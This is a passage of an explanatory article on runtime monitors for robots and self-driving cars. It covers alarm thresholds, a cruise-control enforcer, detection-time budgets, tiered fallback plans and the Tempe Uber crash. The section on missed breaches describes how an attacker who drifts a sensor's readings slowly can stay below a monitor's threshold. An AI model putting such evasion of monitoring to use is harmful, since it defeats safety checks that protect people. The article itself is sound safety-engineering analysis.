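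In one example, the gripper must stay empty and the alarm threshold is a distance of 0.409. The distance over four steps is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth step, when the gripper has grasped the object.

Kapoor and colleagues compare two ways to set the monitor's threshold. One picks the threshold that best balances missed events and false reports on labelled recordings, and the other uses conformal prediction to limit the share of missed events. In a simulated driving task, the monitor detected 93 percent of goal arrivals with the conformal threshold, up from 83 percent with the other, but the share of its reports that were correct fell from 87 to 79 percent. A monitor is most needed when the surroundings change, but the conformal guarantee may fail then because it requires new runs to be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

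They also tested the monitor on recordings of real robot arms. It correctly identified the order of a task's phases in four of the five recordings. In the fifth, the embeddings of different phases were too similar to separate. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed events and false reports, the monitor scored 0.81 on average, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model from 2024. The tests did not measure whether the monitor would prevent accidents.

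### Correcting a command before it takes effect

*Runtime enforcement* does more than raise an alarm: it changes a system's unsafe commands, much as a shield does. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simulated cruise control with a faulty controller. The car must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. It starts 95 metres behind at 10 metres per second, and the front car travels at a constant 13.89 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour).

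The enforcer can suppress a command, delay it or insert a new one. In this run it delayed the first command to accelerate by 0.29 seconds, until the gap had grown to 100 metres. It later inserted a command to hold the speed, suppressed another command to accelerate and inserted a command to slow down. After 15 seconds the gap was about 56 metres; without the enforcer, it fell below 10 metres. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds on average to respond to each command.

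This is a single simulated run, and the enforcer protects the car only from the car's own controller. The enforcer's calculations assume that the front car keeps a constant speed, so they are wrong if that car brakes.

### Whether there is enough time

A monitor can prevent harm after an assumption fails only if

detection delay + time to reach the fallback < time to harm

All three times start to matter if the front car in this example brakes. Ten seconds into the run, the following car is 73.84 metres behind and travelling at 19.38 metres per second. If the front car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 12.06 metres. The following car can brake at most at 6 metres per second squared, the limit Sarwar and colleagues use, so it needs 31.30 metres to stop.

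Braking postpones a collision as well as preventing it, so it is easiest to treat full braking as the fallback and to measure the time to harm up to the last moment at which full braking still works. To stop 10 metres behind the front car, the following car can travel at most

73.84 + 12.06 − 10 − 31.30 = 44.60 metres

before its brakes take effect. At 19.38 metres per second, this takes 2.30 seconds.

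Suppose a monitor measures the gap once per second and raises an alarm if the gap is at least 2 metres smaller than it would be at constant speeds. The front car's braking creates a 2-metre difference after 0.71 seconds. In the worst case, the monitor takes a reading just before then and the next one a second later, so the detection delay is 1.71 seconds. If the brakes need 0.3 seconds to take effect, the total delay is 2.01 seconds plus a few milliseconds for the calculation, which is short enough for the car behind to stop in time.

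Suppose an engineer requires two readings in a row above the threshold to reduce false alarms. The total time until the brakes work rises to 3.01 seconds, and the car hits the stationary car in front at about 24 kilometres per hour. If the monitor took ten readings per second, it could wait for the second reading and still have the brakes working after about 1.2 seconds, whereas a faster processor would make almost no difference.

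A designer can also lengthen the time to harm, for instance by keeping a larger gap. Software agents often need a similar delay, because a payment may take effect as soon as the agent sends it. If the bank holds each payment for an hour, a monitor has an hour to detect a false invoice.

### Weaker guarantees in reserve

When an assumption fails, there is rarely time to prove a new guarantee. Ruchkin and colleagues note that repeating the verification while a system is running is very difficult, so designers have to prepare weaker guarantees in advance.

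Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)*, do this with several models of the same environment, each with its own goal. Their example is a robot in a corridor that can walk or run:

| Tier | What the model allows | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Walking and running always succeed | Reach the destination undamaged |
| 2 | Both succeed but may scratch the robot | Reach the destination, scratched or not |
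| 1 | Walking may fail, and running may break the robot | Return to base unbroken |

A lower tier allows everything a higher one does, and possibly more. The robot starts with the model in tier 3. If it observes something that this model rules out, it switches to a lower tier that allows what happened and gives up as few assumptions as possible. A scratch moves the robot to tier 2, and a failed step moves it to tier 1.

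The plan for each tier has to work from every state in which the robot might switch to that tier. This restricts the robot even before anything goes wrong. In the tier 3 model, running is harmless and is the fastest way to the destination. But if that model is wrong, running may break the robot, and a broken robot can't achieve any of the three goals. The robot therefore has to walk from the start. It can use the stronger assumption to aim for a better result, but not to justify a risk of making the weaker goals unachievable.

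Ciolek and colleagues assume that the robot sees the whole state, so it notices every scratch. With hidden state, the robot may miss a breach and keep ruling out states based on the broken assumption. One remedy would be to keep a separate belief support for each tier. In the row of five cells, the robot could track where the obstacle might be if it moves at most one cell per step, and where it might be if it moves at most two. When an observation refutes the first limit, the second support still contains the true state, provided the second limit has held all along. The robot must also have avoided any position, such as the ramp, from which it could not stay safe under the second limit.

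A brief violation doesn't always require a weaker guarantee. Some of the controllers that Bloem and colleagues surveyed can recover from a limited number of violations. A proof can also allow for brief faults from the start. According to Li and colleagues, for example, the proof in Yang and Ozay's *Safety Control Synthesis for Systems with Missing Measurements* (2021) holds as long as at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing.

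For example, in the row of seven cells with the crossing in the middle, the obstacle moves at most one cell per step and an accurate sensor reports its position. If the robot last saw the obstacle in an end cell, it can safely cross after missing one report, but not after missing two in a row. It will never miss two in a row if at most one of any five consecutive reports goes missing. To check this assumption, the monitor only has to count missing reports. When two of the last five are missing, the robot stops crossing and waits.

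### Breaches that a monitor misses

A monitor that uses the agent's sensors also has their blind spots. Suppose a breach changes none of the signals that the monitor receives. As with the hacked camera, the monitor must then behave the same way with and without the breach:

Pr(alarm | breach) = Pr(alarm | no breach)

A monitor that raises false alarms 1 percent of the time will detect only 1 percent of such breaches, however sophisticated it is. Another sensor can help, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other physical AI systems, warns that backup components may share software, calibration or a power supply. A single fault can then disable both the agent's sensor and the one meant to check it.

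An adversary can also keep a breach below the threshold. Suppose an attacker controls the cruise control's distance sensor and adds another half metre to the reported gap every second. If the monitor compares each reading only with a prediction from the previous one, the difference never reaches the 2-metre threshold. After 20 seconds, the real gap is 10 metres smaller than the reported one.

Even a timely alarm helps only if the fallback is safe without the broken assumption. If a car pulls over because its cameras have failed, it can't rely on those cameras to find a clear space at the roadside. The driverless Cruise car's move to the roadside in San Francisco failed in this way. Stopping can also be unsafe, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone. A designer can't simply hand control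 to a person either, because operators may lack the information, time or authority to intervene.

### The case for imperfect monitors

A monitor can reduce harm even when it can't guarantee safety. Suppose broken assumptions would cause 10 accidents per million hours of driving. If the monitor detects the broken assumption in time in 80 percent of these cases, and the fallback then prevents the accident in 90 percent of those, the rate falls to 2.8 accidents per million hours.

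False alarms reduce this benefit. If the monitor causes 1,000 unnecessary emergency stops, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, the expected total rises to 3.8 accidents. If the chance is 1 in 100, the total is 12.8, and the cars would be safer without the monitor. The tests by Kapoor, Sarwar and their colleagues didn't measure accidents on real roads or in real workplaces, so they don't provide these figures. As with filters for prompt injection, a good detection rate for accidental breaches is also weak evidence that the monitor would detect deliberate attacks.

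A simple monitor might have prevented the Uber crash in Tempe. The software repeatedly changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg, which was a visible sign that its predictions were unreliable. The car was about 112 metres away when its sensors first detected her and could have stopped within 60 metres, so a monitor would have had about 2.6 seconds to raise an alarm. It would not have needed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The car could have started to slow down gently at the first signs of trouble instead of delaying its response, and slowing gently does little harm if the alarm is false.
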